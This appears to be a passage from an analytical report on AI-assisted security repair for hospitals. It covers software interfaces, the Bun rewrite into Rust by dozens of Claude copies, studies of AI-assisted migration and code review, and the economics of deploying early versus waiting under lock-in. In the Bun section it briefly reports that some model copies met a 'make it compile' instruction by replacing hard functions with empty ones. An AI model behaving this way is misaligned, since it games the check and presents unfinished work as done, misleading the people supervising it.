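An *interface* is the agreed form in which two parts of a system exchange data and requests. If the interface stays the same, engineers can replace the program on either side without rewriting the other. OSS-CRS applies this idea to the jobs that every finalist had to do.

The operator lists the systems to use in one configuration file, with limits on processors, memory and spending. The framework prepares each system's tools, builds the target program and then starts the search. The systems communicate only through files in a shared folder. These files are of agreed types, such as a starting input for a fuzzer, an input that triggers a flaw, a patch or a report of a suspected flaw. One team's repair agent can use an input that another team's fuzzer found. If one system crashes, the others continue.

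Repair agents benefit most from this arrangement. An agent sends its patch to the framework, which rebuilds the program and runs the automatic checks. Chin and colleagues added a repair agent based on Claude Code in about one person-day, and the agent contained no code for building software. They have not yet measured how much better several systems perform together than one alone.

The framework also handles changes of model. A system requests a model by name, and the operator chooses which model that name refers to. When the paper came out, one of the ported programs listed ten required models, including a specific version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Anthropic had switched off the month before. An operator could point the old name at a newer model without changing the program, although the program's prompts would still have been written for the old model.

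Anthropic reached a similar design for its hosted agent service after starting with a worse one. Its engineers first put the scaffold, the session record and the workspace where the model runs code into a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. When a container stopped responding, engineers couldn't easily tell why, and they couldn't freely look inside because it often held customers' data. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the scaffold themselves.

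The engineers then separated the three parts. The scaffold now uses a workspace like any other tool, sending it a name and some input and getting text back. If a workspace fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new one. If the scaffold fails, a new copy reads the session record and continues from the last event. Sessions also no longer wait for a workspace they may never use, which cut the typical delay before the first word of an answer by about 60%.

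Anthropic compares this to the command that programs use to read a file. The same command works on a disk from the 1970s and on a modern solid-state drive because it hides how the device stores data. The hospital group could ask for the same separation between its repair records, the AI that proposes repairs and the equipment that tests those repairs. It could then replace the AI and keep the records and test equipment.

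### When the interface reflects an old limit

A stable interface can itself limit a successor, because its designers have to decide what may pass through it based on the models they have at the time.

The single container at Anthropic was partly a decision of this kind. Earlier models could not manage several workspaces at once, so the engineers gave them one. Stronger models could manage many, and the single container then became the limitation, because when it failed, the model lost access to every workspace. Anthropic could correct this because it owned both sides of the interface. If thousands of customers had written software that assumed one workspace per agent, correcting it would have taken much longer.

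OSS-CRS works only on projects in the format of OSS-Fuzz, the testing setup used in the competition, and each project needs at least one *harness*, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. The format was a sensible choice because more than 1,000 open-source projects already use it. But as Chin notes, the harnesses also define which threats the systems look for.

A stronger model might read the code of a hospital portal and find that any employee can open any patient's file. Opening a file this way doesn't crash the portal, and a harness that tests how the portal reads image files would never reach the flaw. OSS-CRS could report the finding, but its automatic check would probably have no triggering input to run. An organization that counted only flaws with a triggering input would then undervalue a model that found more important flaws without one. The maker of an infusion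 pump might also have no harnesses, or might refuse to release the code.

Tests can also preserve old limits. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had a test that gave it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error. A new version used memory more efficiently and read the whole file without an error, so it failed the test.

Designers can reduce the problem by adding a second interface beside the first. Linux, for example, added a faster method for reading files in 2019 but kept the traditional command. Storage devices had become so quick that making a separate request for each read wasted time. Old programs kept working, and new ones could use the faster method, but somebody has to maintain and secure both interfaces.

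The hospital group's vendor could check for such limits each time it changes models. It could let the new model work directly on a test copy of the hospital's systems, without the usual interface, and list any useful finding or action that the interface doesn't support. That list would show which parts of the interface to change more reliably than guessing years in advance what a later model might need.

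### The Bun rewrite

People who worry less about lock-in have a strong counterargument. If stronger AI can rewrite software with little effort, it can also do the migration, so switching will get easier just as the successor arrives. The best evidence is Bun's rewrite in a new programming language.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, which has over 22 million downloads a month, and wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The team kept finding crashes and leaks caused by memory management mistakes, many of which the Rust language prevents automatically. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that converting it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, with no time for anything else, and he would never have done it that way.

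In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies of an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three files, it converted all 1,448. Two other copies checked each piece of new code. They were given only the change and told to find reasons it was wrong.

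None of the new code worked at first. The copies fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling, then worked through the failing tests until all of them passed on six types of computer. Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, the copies overwrote one another's work, so he restricted the commands they could use. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He mostly corrected the instructions and let the model redo the work rather than fixing the code himself.

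The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, all since fixed. It also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Several of the new faults came from behavior that nobody had thought of as a feature. For instance, the old program ignored a stray byte at the end of some text files, and the new one crashed on it. In another case, a check that Zig always ran also updated a list. The matching Rust check runs only in test versions, so the finished program stopped updating the list.

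Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, and the count of 19 includes only faults found in the first two months. There is some outside confirmation that the new version works. Anthropic's Claude Code, which many people use daily, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, published a way for users to check this on their own machines. The new version was still only a preview when he wrote in July.

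Bun was also an unusually favorable case. Its test suite makes over a million checks, and because the suite is written in a third language, it worked unchanged on the new code. The team could use the old program as an exact model of what the new one should do. The same team owned everything, and Sumner could approve the change himself.

Most importantly, he deliberately kept Bun's architecture and changed only its programming language, asking for a translation as close to the original as possible. A hospital that moves to a successor wants different behavior, such as a better way of choosing repairs, so it can't check the parts that matter most by comparing their behavior with the old program's.

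### Results from larger companies

Some large companies have measured how much of an AI system's migration work their engineers kept. The migrations took place in 2024 and 2025, with weaker models than the one Sumner used.

In 2025, Google engineers described 39 related migrations that three developers carried out over a year. The developers submitted 595 changes, about 74% of them generated by a language model, and estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Airbnb used a model to convert nearly 3,500 test files to a new testing tool in six weeks, a job it had estimated would take a year and a half. The automated process handled 75% of the files in its first four hours and reached 97% after four days of adjustments, and engineers finished the rest. Amazon's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's developers had accepted 79% of the automatic changes for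 a Java upgrade without editing them. Amazon sells the tool they used.

These figures suggest that AI cuts the labor of routine migrations by at least half, and often by much more. But they measure how much of the work passed tests or satisfied engineers, and do not count faults that users found later. Migrated code, like an AI-written repair, can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

In the Airbnb example, most files were easy, and the effort shifted to the last 3%, about 100 files, which needed people. In a hospital, the equivalent might be the connections to the oldest devices, whose makers no longer exist and whose behavior nobody has written down.

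### Human review as the next limit

Bun added about a million lines of new code. At 400 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful reading, one person would need about 2,500 hours to review them, more than a working year. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on the tests and the AI reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year using AI. The researchers analyzed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

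Output per active developer had doubled ten months after the announcement. He et al. compared each developer before and after adopting AI, removed trends that affected everybody, and estimated the gain from AI itself at about 1.5 times. The total number of changes more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

The company coped mostly by relying on automated review. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human review also became shallower, with reviewers leaving written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%.

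Human review therefore limits the speed of a migration only if the organization requires it. This company largely stopped requiring it, and the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is some evidence that the lost reviews had not been catching many serious errors. However, He and colleagues point out that the reversal rate does not capture security incidents or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. A software company can also reverse a bad change in minutes, while a hospital may not discover a faulty repair to a ventilator until a patient needs it.

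Other evidence on the burden of review is mixed. At the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, but needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for it.

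The study by He and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that AI will help as much with old systems as with new ones. This matters for hospitals, whose oldest software is usually what they most need to replace. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

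Making code easier to write can even make a later migration larger. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million during the study, though not all of that growth came from AI. If the hospital group's staff can write a new connection to the repair service in an afternoon, they will probably write more of them, and each one will need checking when the successor arrives.

### Which switching costs AI lowers

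The table sorts the hospital group's likely costs by how much AI could reduce them.

| Cost | What AI can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting connections to other programs | Translate the code quickly | Find behavior that nobody documented |
| Converting records | Write and run a converter | Get access to the data and fill in missing details |
| Writing tests | Produce a large number of them | Decide whether the old behavior was right |
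| Approval | Prepare evidence and make a first review | Have a person accept responsibility |
| Trust | Compare the old and new systems on the same cases | Wait for rare failures to show up |
| Contracts | Find the exit terms | Pay the fees and serve out the minimum term |
| Coordination | Write adapters between old and new systems | Agree with other hospitals on a format and a date |

Suppose the move would take 12 person-months by hand, with six spent on the first three rows and six on the others. If AI made the first half ten times cheaper, the total would fall to 6.6 person-months, a saving of 45%. If it made the first half free, the total would still be six. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times cheaper, the fraction that remains is

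1 − *s* + *s*/*k*.

Further improvements in translation soon make little difference, and the approvals and negotiations determine how long the move takes. The saving would shrink if the AI produced more code and reviewers needed more time as a result. If the second half grew by a quarter, for example, the total would be 8.1 person-months.

An AI system can create **tests** for the successor by running the early service thousands of times and recording the results, much as Bun's old version served as the reference for its new one. But if the early service had always installed a harmful repair on one type of monitor, the successor would have to install it too in order to pass. The hospital's engineers would have to review the cases where the two systems disagreed and decide which was right.

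Approval involves more than slow paperwork, so better AI will not simply remove it. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes an extension of OSS-Fuzz that sends maintainers automatically generated patches with its reports of flaws. Google tests each patch, and during the trial period its engineers also review every one. If a project restricts AI-written code, Google sends it no patches, however good they are. The project's maintainers have the right to refuse, and a hospital's clinical staff and insurer may have similar rights over a new repair service.

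The Open Source Security Foundation, which adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026, plans to have people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. Diecks says this should make the findings accurate and respect maintainers' time. The checks add human work to a process whose technical steps have become much easier.

These remaining obstacles may shrink somewhat as people get used to AI. A hospital that had watched AI reviewers catch real errors for two years might reasonably require fewer human signatures. It would have to run such a system to get that experience, so a group that had used an early defense and kept good records might approve the successor sooner than one that had waited.

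AI could also reduce the need for hospitals to coordinate a switch to a new system. If hospitals exchange warnings through the early system, an AI-written adapter could translate them between the old and new formats, so hospitals could switch at different times. The early system's vendor would still have to allow the connection, and any warning that the old format could not express would not reach hospitals still using it.

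## Weighing the lessons against the cost of lock-in

The hospital group has to weigh its reasons to act now against its reasons to wait. In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem, whether to clear a forest before anyone knew what it was worth. Their results favor waiting when knowledge comes with time. The case for waiting is weaker when knowledge comes only from acting, as it does with lessons from deployment.

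### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and more information will arrive later. Henry's example was a highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

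Suppose a landowner can turn a forest into farmland worth 100 units. The forest is worth either 160 units or 20, with equal odds, depending on whether its plants yield a useful drug. Its average value is 90, so an owner who compares averages will clear it. But if researchers will know the true value in a year, the owner can wait, at the cost of a year's crops worth 10 units. If the forest turns out to be worth 160, the owner keeps it. If not, the owner clears it and gets 90. These two results average 125, which is more than the 100 from clearing it at once.

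Economists call the 25-unit gain the *quasi-option value*. It exists only because the owner expects to learn something from the research. Without the research, an owner who waited would face the same averages a year later and would have lost a year's crops. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) shows that a standard theory of business investment rests on the same logic, since a firm gains from postponing an investment only if it learns something in the meantime. Some evidence also suggests that people reason this way. In the laboratory tests described in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger 1996), the subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result.

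An irreversible step can still be right. In the example, the owner should clear the forest immediately if the farmland is worth more than 150. The result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices. Later economists found that it can fail when people choose how much to invest and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the investment.

Waiting also does harm, because the hospital group can't make patients' records private again after criminals have published them. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes the same complication in climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too.

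### When the information comes from acting

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish two ways of learning about a project. *Independent learning* comes with time or from separate research. For example, a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing it. *Dependent learning* comes only from the project itself, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing.

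Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing something now, but not necessarily for doing everything. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right amount depends on how quickly further action yields less new information. If the company can learn all it needs to know from one well, it should drill that well before building anything larger. If each further well adds some information, but less than the last, a moderate number may be best. They add that the kind of learning can only be determined from the facts of each case, and that independent learning is often more relevant.

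Both kinds of learning apply to the hospital group. It can find out how good next year's models are just by waiting, because other people will test them and publish the results. But it has to run automatic repairs on its own equipment to learn how its devices and staff respond to them.

Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991) examines a central authority that makes a series of such choices among technologies of unknown merit. The authority uses one technology in each period, which both improves that technology and tests its merit. Cowan found that an authority that plans ahead can get more value from the whole series than an uncontrolled market would. One technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best.

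An unlucky trial could cause this. Suppose repair service A gets 70% of its repairs right and service B gets 80%, but the authority doesn't know these rates. If it tries each service on ten flaws, B will do worse than A about 22% of the time. In that case, the authority sensibly chooses A, which improves with use. A's lead may eventually grow so large that another trial of B no longer seems worthwhile, and nobody discovers the mistake.

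Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, sets out a model of this kind and conjectures from simulations that the more a technology improves with use, the sooner the authority settles on one for good, and the more likely it is to settle on an inferior one. If that is right, a strong learning effect is a reason both to deploy early and to worry about lock-in. However, the model allows only one technology at a time, whereas a hospital group could try two services in different buildings and postpone the choice.

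### The hospital's choice over three years

The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare the group's options over 36 months. Each month, the group loses 10 units if it keeps its present arrangements, 8 with the early system and 3 with the successor. These losses include harm from both attacks and bad repairs. The successor becomes available after 12 months. Without field lessons, the group makes avoidable mistakes with it and loses 5 units a month instead of 3 for the first six months of use. The early system costs 10 units to build. The totals leave out the successor's price because it is the same under every option.

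If the group waits, it loses 10 units a month for 12 months, 5 for the next six and 3 for the last 18:

12 × 10 + 6 × 5 + 18 × 3 = 204.

If it deploys the early system and replaces it on time, it pays 10 to build the system, loses 8 units a month for a year and then loses 3 a month for two years:

10 + 12 × 8 + 24 × 3 = 178.

With probability *p*, however, lock-in delays the successor by 12 months. In each of those months the group loses 8 units instead of 3, so the delay adds 60 units. The expected total for early deployment is 178 + 60*p*. This is less than 204 if *p* is below 26/60, or about 0.43.

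The advantage of 26 units is the 24 saved by a year of better protection plus the 12 saved by the field lessons, minus the 10 that the system costs. In this example, two-thirds of the savings come from protection and one-third from the lessons.

A pilot costs 4 units. Suppose it teaches the same lessons but is too small to protect anybody and creates no lock-in. The group then loses 10 units a month for the first year and 3 a month afterward:

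4 + 12 × 10 + 24 × 3 = 196.

This always beats waiting, and it beats the ordinary early system if *p* is above 0.30.

The group could also pay 5 units more for an early system that is easier to replace because other software can read its records and its connections follow a published interface. Suppose this cuts the delay from 12 months to 3. Lock-in then adds 15 units, and the expected total is 183 + 15*p*. The extra spending is worth it if *p* is above 5/45, or about 0.11.

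| Option | Total loss | If *p* is 0.1 | If *p* is 0.3 | If *p* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| Pilot | 196 | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Ordinary early system | 178 + 60*p* | 184 | 196 | 208 |
| Replaceable early system | 183 + 15*p* | 184.5 | 187.5 | 190.5 |

With all four options available, the ordinary system is best if *p* is below 0.11 and the pilot is best if *p* is above 0.87. The replaceable system is best in between, and waiting is never best.

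The replaceable system does so well because of the assumption that 5 units will remove nine months of delay. If they removed only three months, the expected total would be 183 + 45*p*, and the replaceable system would never be the cheapest choice. The ordinary system would be better at low values of *p* and the pilot at high ones. A vendor's promise of easy replacement is therefore worth testing before the group pays for it.

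The break-even value of *p* also depends on when the successor arrives. If the successor were 24 months away instead of 12, the early system would protect the group for twice as long, and the break-even would rise from 0.43 to 0.83. If it were six months away, the break-even would fall to 0.23.

### If the lessons are worthless

Suppose all of the group's lessons lose their value when the model changes. Every option then includes six months at 5 units with the successor model, which adds 12 units to each total except the one for waiting.

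| Option | Useful lessons | Worthless lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 204 | 204 |
| Pilot | 196 | 208 |
| Ordinary early system | 178 + 60*p* | 190 + 60*p* |
| Replaceable early system | 183 + 15*p* | 195 + 15*p* |

The ordinary system is now better than waiting only if *p* is below 14/60, or about 0.23. The pilot is worse than waiting because it uses 4 units and gives the group nothing in return. The replaceable system is still better than waiting if *p* is below 0.6, since it provides a year of protection even if the group learns nothing useful from it.

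The break-even also falls to 0.23 if the lessons are valuable but would reach the group anyway. Suppose other hospitals publish everything the group needs to know during the first year. Waiting then costs 120 + 72 = 192 units, while the early system still costs 178 + 60*p*, which is again 14 units less before counting lock-in. Managers judging how much a deployment will teach them should count only what they could not learn by waiting.

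Most real cases will fall between these extremes. If the lessons save *L* units, early deployment beats waiting when *p* is below (14 + *L*)/60, and the pilot beats waiting when *L* is more than 4.

The size of the change from one system to the next may affect *L*. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models people who become more productive as they use a technology but lose some of that expertise when they switch. They lose more when the technological leap is larger, and the prospect of a temporary drop in productivity can stop them from upgrading at all.

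This could hurt the hospital group in two ways. If the successor works very differently, the staff's experience with the early system may save less than 12 units. The staff may also have become so good at running the early system that the successor's first months look unattractive, which raises *p*.

### How much progress the early system can absorb

The analysis so far assumes that the early system stays the same until the group replaces it. In practice, the vendor might upgrade it to a newer model, giving the group some of the improvement. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) examines how such upgrades affect the choice between deploying, piloting and waiting.

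In Tewari's model, a firm that deploys now pays the full installation cost, earns something immediately and later gets a share, ρ, of any improvement in AI. ρ ranges from 0, where the installed system never improves, to 1, where it benefits fully from each advance. A firm that runs a pilot pays a smaller cost and becomes better at using AI, then decides whether to deploy after seeing how far AI has advanced. A firm that waits makes the same decision later, but without the added skill.

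In his main example, today's AI is worth 1 and next period's is expected to be worth 1.8. If ρ, the share of that expected progress a deployed system could absorb, is 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If ρ is 0.8, the value of deployment rises to 0.358 and the firm should deploy. The pilot and deployment are worth the same when ρ is about 0.48, so early deployment is justified if the system could absorb at least half of the progress.

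Faster progress can raise that requirement. If the firm expects next period's AI to be worth 2.4, the pilot is worth 0.726 and deployment is better only when ρ is above about 0.73. The expected improvement makes AI more valuable, but it also raises the value of being free to choose a better system later. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox".

The same effect is milder in the hospital example. Suppose the successor cuts monthly losses to 2 units instead of 3, and to 4 instead of 5 during the first six months without lessons. Total losses are then 154 + 72*p* with early deployment and 180 with waiting. Both totals are lower than before, but the break-even value of *p* falls from 0.43 to 0.36, because each month of delay adds more to losses when the successor is better.

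Tewari's paper is theoretical, and he chose the numbers to illustrate the possible outcomes. He works for a firm that invests in AI companies and discloses that he may hold investments that these questions affect. His model also treats flexibility as free and assumes that a company running a pilot knows how much it will learn. He acknowledges both simplifications, but a hospital would have to pay for flexibility and might learn less than it hoped.

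### Early sales and the successor

The calculation assumes the successor arrives on the same date whatever hospitals do. But sales of the early system could give its vendor the money and experience to build a successor sooner. They could also delay a successor by using up hospitals' budgets and engineers' time, or by leading investors to believe the market has no room for a rival.

Suppose widespread early deployment brought the successor forward by two months. The expected total loss for a hospital group that deployed would fall to 168 + 60*p*, which is less than the 204 units each group would lose if they all waited, provided *p* is below 0.60. If early deployment instead delayed the successor by three months, the total would be 193 + 60*p* and the break-even would fall to 0.18. The better choice therefore depends on which effect occurs when *p* is between 0.18 and 0.60, a range that includes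 many plausible values. Cases such as SAGE and EINSTEIN don't clearly show which effect is more likely.

One group's purchase will hardly affect when the successor arrives. If other hospitals' purchases bring it forward by two months, a group that waits also benefits. Its total falls from 204 to 190, and its break-even falls from 0.43 to 0.37. So each group may prefer to let others finance the successor, even if all would do better by deploying early.

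### Adapting attackers

The early system's monthly loss of 8 units may not stay constant. Suppose attackers learn to get around the system after six months, and the group's losses return to 10 a month. Early deployment then costs 190 units if the group replaces the system on time. Each month of delay now adds 7 units of loss, because the group loses 10 instead of 3, so the cost of lock-in rises to 84 units. The break-even value of *p* falls to 14/84, or about 0.17.

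Adaptation might also shorten the delay if somebody notices that the defense has stopped working, since it would then be easier to abandon. BioWatch and EINSTEIN ran for more than a decade before their operators could say how well they worked. If the hospital group's early system had the same problem, managers might keep it because they still believed the original figure of 8 units.

Attackers' progress can also increase the losses from waiting. If AI lets attackers exploit flaws faster, a group with no new defense might lose 12 units a month instead of 10, which would bring the total loss from waiting to 228. If the early system still held losses to 8, deploying it would be better as long as *p* was below 0.83. The comparison depends on how attackers' progress affects the difference between a group with the early system and a group without it, so an improvement that hurts both equally leaves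 the comparison almost unchanged.

If the system never worked and losses stayed at 10 units a month, early deployment would cost 202 + 84*p* units. With no chance of lock-in, its lessons would barely outweigh its cost, and even a 3% chance would make it worse than waiting. The pilot would provide the same lessons for 6 units less.

### Lessons that help other hospitals

The hospital group counts only its own losses, but its lessons may also be useful to others. Suppose two similar groups are considering the 4-unit pilot, and the lessons from either group's pilot would help both equally. If neither runs a pilot, each loses 204 units. If only one does, it loses 196 and the other, which gets the lessons without running a pilot, loses 192. Each group would rather run the pilot than have nobody run it, but would prefer that the other go first, so both could end up waiting and losing 204 units.

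Sharing the cost would solve this. If ten groups divided the 4 units equally, each would lose 192.4. A government agency or an insurer could also pay for the pilot if the hospital agreed to publish its failures as well as its successes.

Shared lessons can also justify a deployment that isn't worthwhile for the hospital that runs it. If *p* is 0.5, the ordinary early system costs the hospital 208 units, 4 more than waiting. But if full deployment is the only way to learn, and the lessons save 12 units at each of five other groups, the hospital and those groups together gain 56. The hospital would need at least 4 units in compensation to break even.

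These gains assume that the lessons apply elsewhere. Two hospitals may have different devices, so some failures will appear at only one of them. If the other groups each got half the benefit, the total gain would fall to 26 units. The pioneer's lock-in may affect them too. If everybody ends up using the first hospital's custom format to exchange warnings, the others will find it harder to adopt the successor.

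### Estimating the chance of lock-in

Managers can't look up *p* in a published table. Well-known cases such as SHA-1 and BioWatch are a poor guide to it, because they are well known partly for lasting so long, and few people write histories of systems that users replaced on schedule.

The group's own history is a better starting point. Suppose four of its last ten major software replacements ran at least a year late. This gives an estimate of 0.4 for *p*, but with only ten cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.74. Depending on where *p* falls in that range, the ordinary early system could be better than both waiting and the pilot, or worse than both.

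It may help to estimate the length of the delay instead. In the example, each month of delay subtracts 5 units, so deploying the ordinary system is better than waiting if the expected delay is less than 26/5, or 5.2 months, and better than the pilot if it is less than 3.6 months. Managers can then account for both a likely delay of two months and a small chance of two years, without treating lock-in as all or nothing.

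They may not need a precise figure. If they are confident only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the ordinary system will cost between 190 and 208 units and the replaceable one between 186 and 190.5. The replaceable system is better across the whole range and also beats the pilot. More research into *p* would be useful only if it could change the choice.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a test could reveal before the group signed whether lock-in would occur. The group would choose the ordinary system if the test showed no lock-in, at a cost of 178, and the pilot if it showed lock-in, at a cost of 196. The average cost is 187, compared with 190.5 for the replaceable system, so a perfect test would be worth up to 3.5 units. This is the value of information that Arrow and Fisher described, applied to lock-in. A real test would be imperfect and therefore worth less.

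Managers can look for the following signs before they sign and while the system is running.

| What to check | Suggests a higher *p* | Suggests a lower *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Past replacements | Similar systems stayed long after the group had chosen a better one | The group replaced them on schedule |
| Records | Only the vendor's software can read them | Staff have loaded an export into another product |
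| Connections | Their number grows every month, and some rely on undocumented behavior | There are few, and all use a published interface |
| Outside rules | An insurer or auditor names the product or its method | The rules name a result that any good product can achieve |
| Other hospitals | They exchange warnings in a format that only this product reads | The shared format works with several products |
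| Alternatives | Nobody has tried a rival on the group's devices | A rival already runs on some devices |
| Budget | It covers only renewal | It includes money for testing and moving to a successor |
| Model changes | Each new model requires months of custom work | The vendor has changed models without disrupting the hospital |

Nobody appears to have tested how well these signs predict delays across a large number of buyers. Some of the signs also overlap. For example, a hospital that has tried a rival will usually have exported its records to do it, so the two aren't independent evidence.

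Evidence from an actual attempt to switch products deserves the most weight. A vendor can promise an open export format in a contract, but if engineers take six months to move one ward's devices to another product, the promise isn't enough. If they take a week, managers can reasonably lower their estimate of how hard it would be to switch, though the rest of the hospital may have older and more difficult equipment.

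After installation, growth in the number of connections is a useful warning, because lock-in lasts longest when the installed system's value grows as fast as its successor's lead. Managers could count the connections each month and record how many would need new code if the group left. A rising count is a reason to move those connections to a published interface before there are too many, but not to remove the system, since the increase can also mean that staff find the service useful.

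Tewari recommends deciding in advance which results would turn a pilot into a full deployment and which would end it. The hospital group could do the same for lock-in, for example by agreeing to pause new installations if a yearly trial move takes more than three months or if the vendor refuses to export failed repairs. It should set these limits before the staff depend on the service, while stopping is still easy.
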